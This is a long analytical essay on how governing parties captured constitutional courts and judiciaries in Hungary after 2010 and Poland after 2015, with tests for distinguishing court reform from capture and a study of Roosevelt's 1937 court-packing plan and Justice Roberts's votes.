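Three Hungarian rights organizations, the Eötvös Károly Institute, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, picked 23 politically important decisions from September 2011 to September 2014 for their *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges* (2015). They judged whether each outcome served the government's probable interests. None of the ten decisions made before the one-party-elected judges gained a majority in April 2013 did, but ten of the thirteen made afterwards did.

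If timing made no difference, all ten pro-government rulings would fall in the later group about once in 4,000 tries, so luck is not a serious explanation. Selection might explain the pattern, since critics of the government chose and coded the cases. The law had also changed, because the Fourth Amendment made some previously unconstitutional measures constitutional. The study's record of individual judges is more persuasive than its totals. Six of the eight judges Fidesz chose sided with the government in more than 80 percent of their cases. Those who sat before April 2013 had mostly sided with it in dissent, and afterwards the same opinions prevailed. Stumpf was an exception, siding with the government in only about a third of his cases.

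Szente's 2016 study covered all 37 divided rulings that the full court issued between 2010 and 2014 on laws or other measures of the new majority. The court does not publish its votes, so he worked from the published opinions.

| Judges | Share of positions favoring the government |
|---|---|
| István Balsai, the highest of the Fidesz choices | 97% |
| Fidesz choices since 2010, leaving out one former Socialist | 81% |
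| Péter Paczolay, the only judge both sides had backed | 43% |
| Judges whom left-wing parties had nominated | 15% |
| András Bragyova, the lowest of those | 3% |

Leaving out unanimous rulings exaggerates how divided the judges were, but there were only nine, and Szente found that including them changed little. The left's nominees voted about as predictably as Orbán's, though the laws of those years were unusually open to challenge. Szente attributes the pattern to judges agreeing with the parties that nominate them. If he is right, the government had little need to threaten or instruct judges once it alone could choose them.

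Packing the court did not produce prompt deference, according to research from JUDICON, a project that codes the rulings of European constitutional courts. *Constitutional Judges as Strategic Actors in Hungary*, which covers 1990 to 2020, found that the court constrained parliament more heavily between 2010 and 2013 than in any earlier period. In *Hungarian Constitutional Court*, JUDICON researchers Gyulai, Pócza and Dobos add that the judges had split along party lines well before 2010. Pócza and three co-authors found that between 1990 and 2018 right-leaning courts struck down the laws of left-wing majorities more readily, while left-leaning courts treated both sides about equally.

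These findings fit well with a threshold, where rulings changed sharply only once enough new judges had joined the court. They count against the view that Fidesz corrupted a neutral court overnight. A conference paper summarized on JUDICON's *New homepage* (2020) reports that rulings did not change radically until judges elected after 2010 were the majority. In *Stronger Than They Seem*, an Oxford thesis on Hungary and Poland, Sheets (2021) also found tentative evidence that the legal changes made rulings against the government less likely, partly because judges chosen by more political procedures favored the government.

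Szente (2023), in *Court-Packing Accomplished*, reports that the captured court has often upheld laws whose constitutionality was in serious doubt and has several times put off awkward decisions. One such case concerned a 2017 law setting conditions that the Central European University, founded by the financier George Soros, could not practically meet. The court set up a working group, then announced that it would wait for the EU's Court of Justice to rule, something it had never done before. By the time the EU court ruled against Hungary in 2020, the university had moved to Vienna. The Constitutional Court closed the case in 2021 because the law had changed.

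The court also helped the government when it lacked the votes to amend the constitution. Fidesz did not have two-thirds of parliament between 2015 and 2018 and could not pass an amendment against the EU's plan to distribute asylum seekers. In 2016 the court found that it could review whether EU measures violated Hungary's "constitutional identity", a concept new to Hungarian law. Vincze notes that the court's president assigned the case to himself, although he was not an expert in the field.

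### The government's case

Fidesz's broadest argument was that the old order had no democratic origin. Hungarian Review's *May There Be Peace, Freedom and Accord* points out that nobody had elected either the negotiators of 1989 or the last communist parliament, which enacted their agreement, whereas in 2010 voters gave one party a landslide. Scheppele replies that Fidesz never told voters it would replace the constitution, that its support fell once it began doing so, and that it never asked them to ratify the result. This reply seems strong, because a party sure of its mandate for a new constitution could have held a referendum.

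The other argument was that the constitutional court's judges in the 1990s had been too activist and had taken decisions that belonged to parliament. *The Hungarian Constitutional Court's Place in the Constitutional System of Hungary*, a sympathetic account of what it calls the "Rule of Law Revolution", draws on scholars who held this view. People could believe this without wanting to help Orbán, since the first court's president had spoken of an "invisible constitution" behind the written one. However, Gyulai and his colleagues find that on politically important questions the first court restricted parliament less than scholars had assumed, which weakens the argument. Even if a court has overreached, judges chosen jointly by several parties can rein it in.

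### The ordinary courts

The Constitutional Court rules on laws, but other judges try politicians and settle disputes over elections and contracts. Lowering their retirement age from seventy to sixty-two forced out almost a tenth of them in 2012. Many were court presidents or heads of panels, because senior posts go to older judges.

In July 2012 the Constitutional Court annulled the change, with seven of its fifteen members dissenting. But the state had already dismissed judges one by one, and the ruling did not order it to reinstate or compensate them. Only the president of the republic and the new National Judicial Office could act on appointments, and neither did.

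The European Commission had meanwhile sued Hungary before the EU's Court of Justice. Hungary defended the new retirement age as a way to align judges with other public employees and make room for younger lawyers. On November 6, 2012, the court accepted those aims but held that such an abrupt cut was unlawful age discrimination. The judgment obliged Hungary to end its breach of EU law but did not cancel individual dismissals, and by then other people held many of the posts. Hungary complied in 2013 by phasing in an age limit of sixty-five and letting the dismissed judges choose between returning to the bench and compensation. Former court presidents could return to their old posts only if these were still vacant, so the government kept most of its new court leaders.

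The National Judicial Office had taken over running the courts in January 2012. Parliament elected its head by a two-thirds majority for a nine-year term. The first was Tünde Handó, a judge married to József Szájer. Vincze explains that the head largely decided who would preside over the twenty regional courts and five higher courts of appeal, and those presidents answered to almost nobody else. A points system ranked candidates for judgeships, but if Handó didn't want the top-ranked candidate, she could cancel the competition, and no court could review her decision. She could also appoint a temporary court president, who was later usually the only candidate for the permanent post.

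The National Judicial Council, a body of judges elected by their peers, was supposed to supervise her but had little power to do so. In 2023, to unlock EU money, Hungary gave the council access to the office's files and required the council's approval to cancel competitions. Vincze thought it too early to say how well this would work.

Individual judges saw that disagreement could damage their careers. Gabriella Szabó, a new judge on probation, asked the EU's Court of Justice about Hungary's treatment of migrants, and her superiors did not make her post permanent. Csaba Vasvári asked the same court about his own independence, and his court president opened disciplinary proceedings against him. From 2018 the Constitutional Court also accepted complaints from state bodies that had lost in the Supreme Court, although such complaints exist to protect people from the state.

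The clearest case of retaliation was against András Baka, who began a six-year term as president of Hungary's Supreme Court in 2009 after sixteen years on the European Court of Human Rights. In 2011 he publicly criticized the retirement plan and other judicial reforms. The new constitution renamed the Supreme Court the Kúria, and transitional rules ended his term on January 1, 2012, three and a half years early. A new law required the Kúria's president to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, which excluded Baka because his years on the European court did not count.

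Baka could not challenge his removal in Hungary because parliament had written it into rules of constitutional rank. In *Baka v. Hungary* (2016), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that Hungary had violated his right of access to a court, and had violated his freedom of expression by removing him for speaking out. It awarded him 70,000 euros in damages, a year after his original term would have ended.

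In Vincze's account, his successor, Péter Darák, cared more about professional standards than political expectations. Parliament then changed the experience rule again, this time to admit András Zs. Varga, a former prosecutor and constitutional judge who had never sat in an ordinary court. The National Judicial Council objected, but its opinion was not binding at the time.

### Prosecutors, broadcasters and long terms

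A government that controls the prosecutor general has less need to control criminal judges. In Hungary the prosecution service has, with few exceptions, the sole right to bring charges. As Vincze points out, it can drop a case, charge only minor figures or choose a lesser offense, and no judge will see the rest of the evidence. Parliament used to elect the prosecutor general by simple majority for six years. After 2010 it required a two-thirds majority and extended the term to nine years, and an incumbent whose term expired stayed in office until parliament elected a successor by that majority. Fidesz elected Péter Polt, a former Fidesz parliamentary candidate, in 2010 and again in 2019.

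Requiring a two-thirds vote to fill a post normally protects its independence, because no party can make the appointment alone. Fidesz had enough seats to do so, and the requirement would obstruct only a later government with a smaller majority.

The Media Council, which licenses broadcasters and supervises their content, has the same design. It is a checking institution only in a loose sense, because it does not review acts of the government, but it influences which of the government's critics can reach an audience. Scheppele notes that the body it replaced had members from across the political spectrum. In 2010 parliament elected the new council's five members to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote, and Fidesz chose all five.

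Bánkuti and Scheppele saw early that such appointments were meant to leave the government with few checks on its own power while giving its loyalists long-term posts from which they could veto what later governments did. *The Changes Undermining the Functioning of a Constitutional Democracy* (Fleck, Kovács and colleagues, 2022) traces how one such body, the Fiscal Council, a panel of budget experts dating from 2009, lost most of its expertise and gained a veto over the national budget. The president may dissolve parliament if it fails to pass a budget by the end of March, so a hostile council and a hostile president could together bring down a government that had done nothing unlawful.

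The Venice Commission's *Hungary* page lists 28 advisory opinions on the country between 2011 and 2025, covering the constitution, the courts, the prosecution service and the media. It also lists László Trócsányi, a former justice minister under Orbán, as Hungary's member of the commission, with Varga as his substitute.

Since 2016 every constitutional judge has been a nominee of the governing parties. In 2025 parliament moved Polt from the prosecution service to a twelve-year term as president of the Constitutional Court, and elected a new prosecutor general for nine years. Both terms would outlast the parliament that Hungarians were due to elect on April 12, 2026, and the one after it.

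## Poland from 2015: capture by a party that could not rewrite the constitution

Jarosław Kaczyński's national-conservative party, Law and Justice, took control of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal within a year and a half of winning the October 2015 election. Kaczyński had promised "Budapest in Warsaw", but he lacked Orbán's two-thirds majority. His party won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, and changing the constitution would have taken 307. It could still pass ordinary laws, and it had an ally in President Andrzej Duda, whom it had backed in that May's election. In *Anti-Constitutional Transformation in Poland*, Wojciech Sadurski argues that the party made up for the missing votes by breaking the constitution and by passing statutes that contradicted it.

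The tribunal has fifteen judges. The Sejm elects each by an ordinary majority for a single nine-year term, so a party that has just won an election must wait for seats to fall vacant. The tribunal usually contains judges chosen by two or three different parliaments.

### Ten judges for five seats

The dispute began before Law and Justice took power. In June 2015 the previous Sejm, led by the centrist Civic Platform, passed a new law on the tribunal. According to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on Amendments to the Act of 25 June 2015* (2016), a working group had proposed letting neutral bodies such as universities and the bar nominate candidates. Deputies dropped the proposal and added a transitional rule that let them fill every seat falling vacant in 2015. Three judges' terms ended on November 6, and two more on December 2 and 8. The outgoing Sejm elected judges to all five seats on October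 8, at its last session. The new Sejm first met on November 12, so the last two seats fell vacant during its term.

Duda swore in none of the five judges. The dates that follow come from the European Court of Human Rights' 2021 judgment in *Xero Flor w Polsce sp. z o.o. v. Poland*. Law and Justice deputies asked the tribunal in October to review the transitional rule, but withdrew the case on November 10, after winning the election. A week later Civic Platform deputies filed the same application against their own side's law, probably hoping the judges would uphold at least part of it.

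On November 25 the new majority passed resolutions declaring that the October elections of judges had no legal effect, without citing any law that allowed this. On November 30 the tribunal told the Sejm not to elect any judges until it had ruled. The Sejm elected five new judges on December 2. Duda swore in four of them at half past one the next morning, hours before the tribunal gave its judgment, and the fifth on December 9.

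The judgment of December 3 went partly against each side. The tribunal held that the right to fill a seat belongs to the Sejm in office on the day the seat falls vacant. The judges reasoned that if a parliament could fill seats early, nothing would stop it from filling those of later years. The old Sejm had therefore validly elected three judges and had no right to elect the other two. The tribunal added that the president must swear in validly elected judges at once, because a president who could refuse would share the Sejm's power to choose them. On December 9 it ruled that the new Sejm could not bring the tribunal to eighteen judges by electing people to the three seats that were already filled.

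| Seats | Fell vacant | Who could fill them, according to the tribunal | Whose judges sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | November 6, 2015 | The old Sejm | The new Sejm's, from December 2016 |
| Two | December 2 and 8, 2015 | The new Sejm | The new Sejm's, from January 2016 |

Duda's office replied that he could not take any more oaths because he had already sworn in five judges. Government experts argued that nobody becomes a judge of the tribunal before taking the oath. The Venice Commission disagreed, pointing out that only a statute, not the constitution, mentions an oath for these judges. It compared the case to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which a new American administration withheld the papers of a justice of the peace whom the departing president had appointed. The US Supreme Court held that the appointment was complete once the departing president had signed the papers and the seal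 was on them.

The commission called the oath "primarily ceremonial", but even the tribunal did not let the three October judges hear cases without it. The tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, gave the new Sejm's judges employee status but no cases. In January 2016 he let the two whose seats had been free hear cases, which gave the tribunal twelve working judges. Poles call the new Sejm's other three judges *dublerzy*, or understudies, as Szczerbiak (2026) notes in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*

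### A law about the court that had to review it

On December 22, 2015, the Sejm passed another law on the tribunal, which took effect six days later, on the day Duda signed it. The law required at least thirteen of the fifteen judges to sit in most important cases, and two-thirds of them to agree. The tribunal also had to hear cases in the order they arrived, usually after months of notice. It had twelve working judges, so Rzepliński could reach thirteen only by admitting one of the understudies.

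The government defended the queue as a way to give citizens a hearing within a reasonable time. The Venice Commission found no backlog that would justify it. The tribunal took 21 months on average to reach a judgment and had only four cases left from 2012 and 2013. A strict queue could also have halted the tribunal's work, because whenever it referred a question to the EU's Court of Justice, every later case would have had to wait for the answer. Under the two-thirds rule, a law could survive an opposition challenge before the full bench and then be struck down by four judges out of seven when a citizen complained about it.

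The tribunal had to decide whether to follow the new law's procedures while reviewing that law. Its judges are subject only to the constitution, so they set the disputed procedures aside, and all twelve heard the case. The two members whom the new Sejm had elected dissented. On March 9, 2016, the tribunal struck down the entire act. Two days later, the Venice Commission, whose opinion Poland's foreign minister had requested, endorsed the decision to set the procedures aside. It observed that parliament could otherwise abolish constitutional review with a one-sentence law that took effect immediately.

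The Polish judges had taken the bolder course that Hungary's judges declined in 2011, and the government ignored them.

### Rulings the government would not print

The constitution makes the tribunal's rulings final and requires the state to publish them immediately. The prime minister refused to publish the March ruling, arguing that the judges had not followed the procedure in the December law. That argument was circular, because the ruling had struck down the procedure. Protesters projected passages of the ruling onto the walls of the prime minister's office, according to European Sources Online.

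Parliament then passed a softer statute in July 2016. It restored decisions by simple majority and left out a power for the president and justice minister to start disciplinary cases against the tribunal's judges. The Council of Europe's *New Polish law on Constitutional Tribunal gives excessive power to parliament* (2016) welcomed both changes but said that other provisions would still delay and obstruct the tribunal's work. One provision ordered the tribunal's president to assign cases to every judge Duda had sworn in, including the understudies. The tribunal struck that down on August 11, and the prime minister refused to publish this ruling too. The government published both rulings in June 2018, with a note that the tribunal had issued them unlawfully and that they concerned statutes no longer in force.

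Swearing in judges was a routine duty of the president, as publishing judgments was of the prime minister, and nobody else could do either if they refused. Refusing therefore gave the executive a veto, without a vote in parliament, over who joined the tribunal and which of its rulings other officials would treat as law.

### A new president for the tribunal

Rzepliński's term ended on December 19, 2016. Stanisław Biernat, who held the constitutional office of vice-president, would normally have taken over. In Sadurski's account, parliament invented the post of "acting president" that month to sideline Biernat. On December 20 Duda gave the post to Julia Przyłębska, one of the two new judges whose seats had been free. She admitted the three understudies the same day and called the judges together to nominate a permanent president.

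Fourteen judges attended the meeting, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025). Eight refused to vote and asked to wait for the absent fifteenth judge. The other six voted anyway, although the constitution required candidates to have majority support, and Duda appointed Przyłębska.

Three of the eight judges who gave Law and Justice its majority in January 2017 had been elected to seats that had already been lawfully filled. Without them, the party would have held five seats and had to wait for more terms to expire.

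The ombudsman challenged the law that had let the understudies in, and in October 2017 a panel of five judges upheld it by four votes to one. Two of the understudies sat on that panel, and one of them, Mariusz Muszyński, presided. The panel reasoned that no earlier ruling had decided the status of any judge whom Duda had sworn in. This had a technical basis, because in January 2016 the tribunal had declined to review the Sejm's resolutions electing individual judges, saying that such resolutions were not legal rules. But it had repeatedly said that the three seats were full. The old tribunal had been more careful about conflicts of interest. In 2015 Rzepliński and two colleagues withdrew from the case on the June law because they had advised on its drafting.

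### What the captured tribunal did

According to Sadurski (2019), in *Polish Constitutional Tribunal Under PiS*, the tribunal effectively checked parliament until 2015, was then paralyzed by new laws, and afterwards actively supported the majority. Voting data fit this account. Kantorowicz, Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues (2025), in *Judicial transformation*, studied the tribunal's constitutional review decisions from 2003 to 2023 and found that agreement with the government's position rose sharply after the 2015 election. The main cause was the arrival of new judges, which fits Szente's findings for Hungary.

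The new tribunal could also impose measures that were awkward for parliament to pass. In October 2020, at the request of a group made up mostly of Law and Justice deputies, it ruled out abortion in cases of severe fetal abnormality, a ban that parliament had never passed. Huge protests followed, and the government waited three months to publish the ruling, evidently finding delay useful even when its own side had won.

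In 2021 the tribunal took the government's side against the EU. On July 14 it held that Poland did not have to obey the EU court's interim orders about the organization of Polish courts. On October 7 it ruled that Polish judges could not use EU law to examine whether the state had appointed other judges properly, though by then many judges had reason to do so.

### The Judiciary Council and the Supreme Court

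Once the tribunal would no longer annul its statutes, the party turned to the other courts. In July 2017 parliament passed three laws on those courts, and people demonstrated in more than 200 towns. Duda unexpectedly vetoed two of the laws. According to Sadurski, Duda then negotiated a compromise in private meetings with Kaczyński, whose only public office was his seat in parliament, while the prime minister and the justice minister stayed outside.

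The revised laws passed in December 2017. On the day Duda signed the Supreme Court law, the European Commission started proceedings against Poland under Article 7 of the EU treaty, which can lead to a country losing its voting rights. The Rafto Foundation's *Timeline constitutional reforms in Poland* quotes the Commission's count of more than thirteen laws on the justice system in two years. ESI's *Poland and the end of the Rule of Law* reports the Commission's warning that no independent tribunal could any longer guarantee that Polish laws were constitutional.

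One of the laws changed the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges for appointment. Judges had previously elected the Council's judicial members from among themselves. The new law cut short the sitting members' terms and had the Sejm elect their successors. Sadurski considers both changes unconstitutional. They affected the courts gradually but widely, because every new judge, from the district courts to the Supreme Court, now needed a nomination from a body that the governing party had filled.

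Another law lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70. The new ages were 65 for men and 60 for women, according to the Polish government's *Non-paper concerning European Commission contribution prepared for the hearing of Poland* (2018). About a third of the judges had to leave unless Duda let them stay, including the court's president, who was in the middle of a six-year term. In October 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the change while it considered the case. Parliament complied by passing a law to reinstate the judges, though Duda took the full 21 days allowed to sign it, according to *A country that punishes*, a report by KOS, a coalition of Polish legal groups. In *Commission v. Poland* (2019), the EU court held that the lower retirement age served no legitimate aim and that Duda's discretion over extensions threatened the judges' independence.

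The EU court's 2012 judgment on Hungary's retirement age came too late to reverse most of the damage. The interim order against Poland came within four months of the forced retirements and required the government to reinstate the judges, so this was the one clear defeat for the ruling party's attempt at capture during these years.

Poland resisted longer over the Disciplinary Chamber, a new part of the Supreme Court that could punish judges. The new Council nominated the chamber's members, and the justice minister, who also ran the prosecution service, gained near-total control over disciplinary cases against ordinary judges. In April 2020 the EU court ordered Poland to stop the chamber from hearing cases against judges. The Constitutional Tribunal's ruling of July 2021 gave the government a reason to disobey. That autumn the EU court began fining Poland a million euros a day for not complying,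 and the EU also withheld payments to Poland. In 2022 parliament abolished the chamber and gave its work to a new one.

### Judgments from Strasbourg and Luxembourg

Until May 2021, the European Court of Human Rights had mostly stayed out of this dispute (Verfassungsblog, 2021). That month it decided a case brought by Xero Flor, a company that grows turf. Boar and deer had damaged the company's turf, and a ministerial rule limited compensation for some of the damage to a quarter of the loss. Xero Flor asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review the rule, but in July 2017 a panel that included Muszyński closed the case by three votes to two.

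The Strasbourg court asked whether Poland had clearly broken its own law in electing Muszyński, whether the breach concerned a fundamental rule about appointing judges, and whether any Polish court could have remedied it. It relied on the tribunal's own rulings of 2015 and 2016 to find a clear breach. It considered the rule fundamental because it determined which parliament could elect a judge, and the government conceded that Polish law gave Xero Flor no way to contest the election. The court therefore held unanimously that Poland had denied the company a "tribunal established by law". It awarded the company 3,418 euros in costs but no compensation for the turf.

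The same reasoning could apply to any decision in which an understudy judge took part. The tribunal's president responded that the Strasbourg court had no legal basis for its ruling (Notes from Poland, *Poland's constitutional court not a tribunal established by law, rules ECHR*, 2021). In November 2021, the tribunal declared that the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights did not apply to its proceedings.

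The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the tribunal last, on December 18, 2025, in case C-448/23. It held that the tribunal's two rulings of 2021 had violated EU law, and that Poland could not use its constitutional identity to escape values it had accepted on joining. It also found such serious faults in the appointment of the three understudy judges and of Przyłębska that the tribunal was not an independent and impartial court under EU law. A former Law and Justice prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation" of power, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). His party had left office two years earlier, so its opponents were now responsible for complying with the judgment.

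### Law and Justice's case

The party's best argument is that the previous majority started the dispute. If all five elections of judges in October had stood, that majority would have chosen fourteen of the fifteen judges. The Venice Commission agreed that the conflict began with the previous Sejm and wrote that both majorities had acted unconstitutionally. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2015) likewise described two parties grabbing seats for partisan gain, though with different degrees of zeal.

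Government officials showed the commission charts that colored each judge by party. The commission objected that judges do not represent the party that elects them and owe it a "duty of ingratitude", and that three of the supposed opposition judges had received votes from both sides. The officials had some reason to worry about partisan judges, since Hungarian judges often sided with the parties that had nominated them. But the tribunal had already corrected the previous Sejm's overreach by giving the new Sejm two of the five seats. After January 2016 the party was fighting for three seats that its predecessors had filled lawfully.

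The Polish government's *White Paper on the Reform of the Polish Judiciary* (2018) defends the wider reforms by citing a 2017 survey in which only 24 percent of Poles thought that courts and judges were independent in all or the great majority of their rulings. Only about a third of judges thought that promotions depended purely on merit. Poland had more than 10,000 judges, more than France, yet a typical contested civil case in a district court took almost eleven months. The Supreme Court still included judges who had imprisoned people under martial law in the 1980s for handing out leaflets or organizing strikes.

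Many of these complaints were fair, though the White Paper also mentions, and disputes, an EU ranking that put Poland a respectable thirteenth for the speed of civil and commercial cases. The remedies were poorly suited to the complaints. Letting the Sejm choose the Council's judges does nothing to shorten lawsuits and is unlikely to persuade people that judges are independent of politicians. A lower retirement age would remove some judges with a communist past, along with all the other judges their age.

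### Breaking the constitution instead of amending it

Sadurski calls the result "anti-constitutional" because the real power lay with a party leader who had no such role under the constitution, officials openly broke constitutional rules, and statutes made changes that should have required an amendment. He stresses that the changes came almost all at once and supported one another. For instance, disabling the tribunal protected new limits on public assembly, and those limits made it harder to protest about the tribunal.

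He also notes that much of the legal form survived. Ministers had individual deputies introduce government bills as their own, because deputies' bills could skip the usual consultations. The understudies, too, were elected by the Sejm, sworn in before the president and announced in the official gazette, but the seats they were elected to were not vacant.

Sadurski leaves open whether the Hungarian or the Polish method is worse. Orbán's changes may last longer, because undoing them takes two-thirds of parliament, but Kaczyński's did more damage to the idea that a constitution is binding. Law and Justice gained its majority on the tribunal in less than half the time Fidesz needed, partly because so many judges' terms happened to end just after the election.

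It also left the legal status of judges in dispute, a problem Hungary avoided. Hungary's constitutional judges were validly elected under the rules then in force, however one-sided those rules had become. In Poland, a litigant could argue that a judge did not hold the office at all, first about the three understudies and later about anyone the new Council nominated. When Law and Justice lost power in December 2023, Poles disagreed about who was a judge and which rulings were valid.

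The governing party captured the Constitutional Tribunal even though it lacked the majority needed to amend the constitution. Only the tribunal could rule that a statute in effect amended the constitution, and it depended on the president to swear in its judges and on the prime minister to publish its rulings.

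## When changing an institution's members is capture and when it is reform

Both majorities in Poland said they were only filling seats, which every constitution has to let somebody do. Kosař and Šipulová's definition of court packing depends on whether a change is irregular, but regular changes can also help a party take over a court, and some irregular changes can repair one. Telling reform from capture therefore requires another test, and each of the obvious ones fails in some cases.

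### Five possible tests

People usually distinguish reform from capture by asking whether the government wants a faster court or a more obedient one. This is hard to judge because motives are mixed and politicians don't announce the bad ones. Checking whether the measure fits the official reason for it partly avoids this problem. If a government complains that judges are overworked and then sends new ones to courts with no backlog, it probably had another motive.

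Another test is whether the change helps the government that makes it. This is easier to observe, but governments rarely repair a court that suits them, so nearly every reform helps the government that makes it in some way. The Nation's *When FDR Took On the Supreme Court* describes a difficult American case. In 1866 Congress cut the Supreme Court to seven authorized seats to deny President Andrew Johnson any appointments, and it restored two seats once Ulysses Grant had won the presidency. Grant nominated two justices on the day the Court ruled against the Republicans' paper money, and the enlarged Court reversed that ruling. The law restoring the seats clearly helped the party that passed it, but it also gave the Court the nine seats that Americans now consider normal.

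Timing is harder to fake, because a majority that delays a change until after the next election doesn't know who will benefit and so has a reason to write a rule it could live with in opposition. Madison proposed such a delay for changes in congressional pay, and his proposal eventually became the Twenty-seventh Amendment. But some defects need fixing sooner. Under such a rule, post-communist governments would have had to leave the old regime's judges in place for years. Delay also offers no protection when the ruling party expects to win again, or when it wants to constrain its successors, as Fidesz did with its nine-year and twelve-year appointments.

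Another test is whether opponents had a part in the change. A rule that requires their votes is unlikely to give one side control of the court. But it also gives a veto to opponents who benefit from the existing arrangement or prefer deadlock, as in Hungary before 2010, when court seats stayed vacant for long periods.

The last test is whether the institution can still rule against the government when it matters, because capture means losing that ability. It may take years of rulings to tell. Until then, the best substitute is whether a member who ruled against the government would keep the job.

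So it seems sensible to treat a change's timing, who benefits from it and the opposition's role in it as warning signs, and to judge whether it is capture or reform by what the institution can still do. A change that gives a government an immediate majority without any opponent's consent is dangerous even if the motive is good, because afterwards only the new members' scruples can prevent capture.

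### Roosevelt's plan of 1937

In 1935 and 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down much of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's program of economic laws. Four conservative justices usually voted against these laws and three liberals for them, so the outcome depended on Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes and Justice Owen Roberts. Roosevelt won re-election in a landslide in November 1936, and on February 5, 1937, he sent Congress a bill to reorganize the federal courts.

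Roosevelt's bill applied to any federal judge who had reached seventy, had served at least ten years and had not left within six months after that. The president would appoint an additional judge for each of them. The bill capped these appointments at fifty and the Supreme Court at fifteen members. Six of the nine justices were over seventy. If none of them left, Roosevelt would have six new seats to fill when the law took effect, thirty days after enactment.

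Roosevelt (1937), in *Message to Congress on the Reorganization of the Judicial Branch*, presented his plan as a matter of workload and age. The Supreme Court had refused to hear 717 of 867 petitions in the previous year. He argued that older judges saw new facts "blurred through old glasses" and that a steady supply of younger ones would help. No judge would have to leave the bench. Congress had changed the number of justices six times since 1789. The House had passed a similar rule in 1869 for judges who would not retire, and attorneys general had requested one for the lower courts every year from 1913 to 1916. One of those attorneys general, James McReynolds, was by 1937 one of the Court's four conservatives and over seventy.

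The Senate Judiciary Committee had a Democratic majority, like the Senate itself, but its report *Reorganization of the Federal Judiciary* (1937) tested the bill against its stated aims and strongly criticized it. Only 24 federal judges were then seventy or older, and only ten of those sat in the 84 district courts, where trials take place. The courts with the oldest judges had the best records for getting through their cases. A president could appoint someone aged 69 years and 11 months, and the rule would not apply to that person for another ten years. The most damaging detail was a clause that cancelled the extra appointment if the older judge died or retired first, which suggested that the bill was meant to get rid of particular judges rather than to increase their number. The committee concluded that the bill "applies force to the judiciary".

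It also claimed that the bill violated every precedent, overlooking that Congress had shrunk the Court under Johnson, which kept him from filling seats, and enlarged it under Grant. Roosevelt was right that the size of the Court had always been up to Congress.

Roosevelt made a franker case on the radio in March. In *Fireside Chat on the Reorganization of the Judiciary*, he argued that voters in three national elections had given Congress and the president a mandate to protect them from another depression, and that the courts were preventing this. This is a more serious argument than the one about workload, because justices with life tenure were blocking a program that voters had repeatedly endorsed, and thirteen of the forty-eight states could block any constitutional amendment. But Roosevelt had not asked voters in 1936 to approve any change to the Court, and Fidesz's later claim to a mandate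 had a similar weakness.

Roosevelt's plan does badly on most of the tests. Its stated motive did not match its text. He would have chosen all the new justices himself, almost at once, without needing any Republican votes. The committee pointed to a slower route, a constitutional amendment that would limit justices' terms or make them retire at a fixed age, which would have bound Roosevelt's own appointees too.

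The Court that Roosevelt shaped through ordinary vacancies continued to rule against presidents. By 1952 he and his Democratic successor, Harry Truman, had appointed all nine justices, and that Court ruled that Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills. Nobody can know whether the enlarged Court that Roosevelt had proposed would have done the same.

Roosevelt refused compromises that would have given him fewer than six seats, because he and his advisers believed that a secure liberal majority required six. By July, Senate majority leader Joseph Robinson was promoting a milder substitute, but he died during the debate. On July 22, 1937, the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, where it was abandoned. Democrats held nearly four-fifths of the Senate, so most of the votes to send it back came from Roosevelt's own party.

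### Did the threat change the Court's votes?

The Court had meanwhile begun to uphold the laws Roosevelt cared about. On March 29, 1937, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, it upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women by five votes to four. Ten months earlier, in *Morehead v. Tipaldo*, it had struck down a similar New York law by the same margin. Owen Roberts was in the majority both times. People called this "the switch in time that saved nine", implying that the threat had worked.

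The simplest version of that story has the dates wrong. Justice Felix Frankfurter obtained a memorandum from Roberts in 1945 and published it after Roberts died, in *Mr. Justice Roberts* (Frankfurter, 1955). According to the memorandum, the justices voted on *Parrish* on December 19, 1936, almost seven weeks before Roosevelt announced his plan, and Roberts voted to uphold the law. The vote was four to four because Justice Harlan Stone was ill. The other justices knew Stone's views, so they waited for him to recover, and he supplied the fifth vote in February.

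Roberts also explained his earlier vote. New York had not asked the Court to overrule *Adkins*, its 1923 decision against minimum wages, but only to rule that the state's law was different, and Roberts could see no difference. The explanation is a little strained, since he had joined without comment an opinion that defended *Adkins* on principle, and he admitted that he should have written separately. He was also defending his reputation nine years after the event. But nearly all historians accept the December date. Frankfurter added that Roberts must have been one of the four justices who voted in November 1936 to uphold New York's unemployment insurance, and that he had written the 1934 opinion upholding the state's control of milk prices.

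Roberts may still have changed abruptly for some other political reason. Ho and Quinn (2010), in *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?*, looked for a break in his voting across all 334 divided cases between February 1932 and June 1941. Their model places each justice on a line from liberal to conservative based on who votes with whom, and it can let Roberts's position jump at a chosen date. Most of the result is visible in the raw figures, even without the model.

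| Court term | Divided cases | Roberts voted with all three liberals | Roberts voted with all four conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 (from February 1932) | 12 | 75% | 25% |
| 1932 | 29 | 48% | 41% |
| 1933 | 27 | 37% | 52% |
| 1934 | 22 | 23% | 64% |
| 1935 | 28 | 18% | 68% |
| 1936 (to mid-1937) | 33 | 73% | 18% |

Roberts had been moving toward the conservatives for years and then reversed in a single term. Ho and Quinn tested each of 61 cases over three years as a possible turning point, to check that they were not finding a break just because they had looked for one. They found no leftward shift before the 1936 term. The shift most likely came early in that term, soon after the election and before Roosevelt announced his court-packing plan.

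This is evidence against some historians' view that the law evolved gradually. It also counts against the explanation that the government had better lawyers, because a new solicitor general had taken over its cases in March 1935 with no visible effect on Roberts. But as Ho and Quinn say, their figures can show that he shifted, not why.

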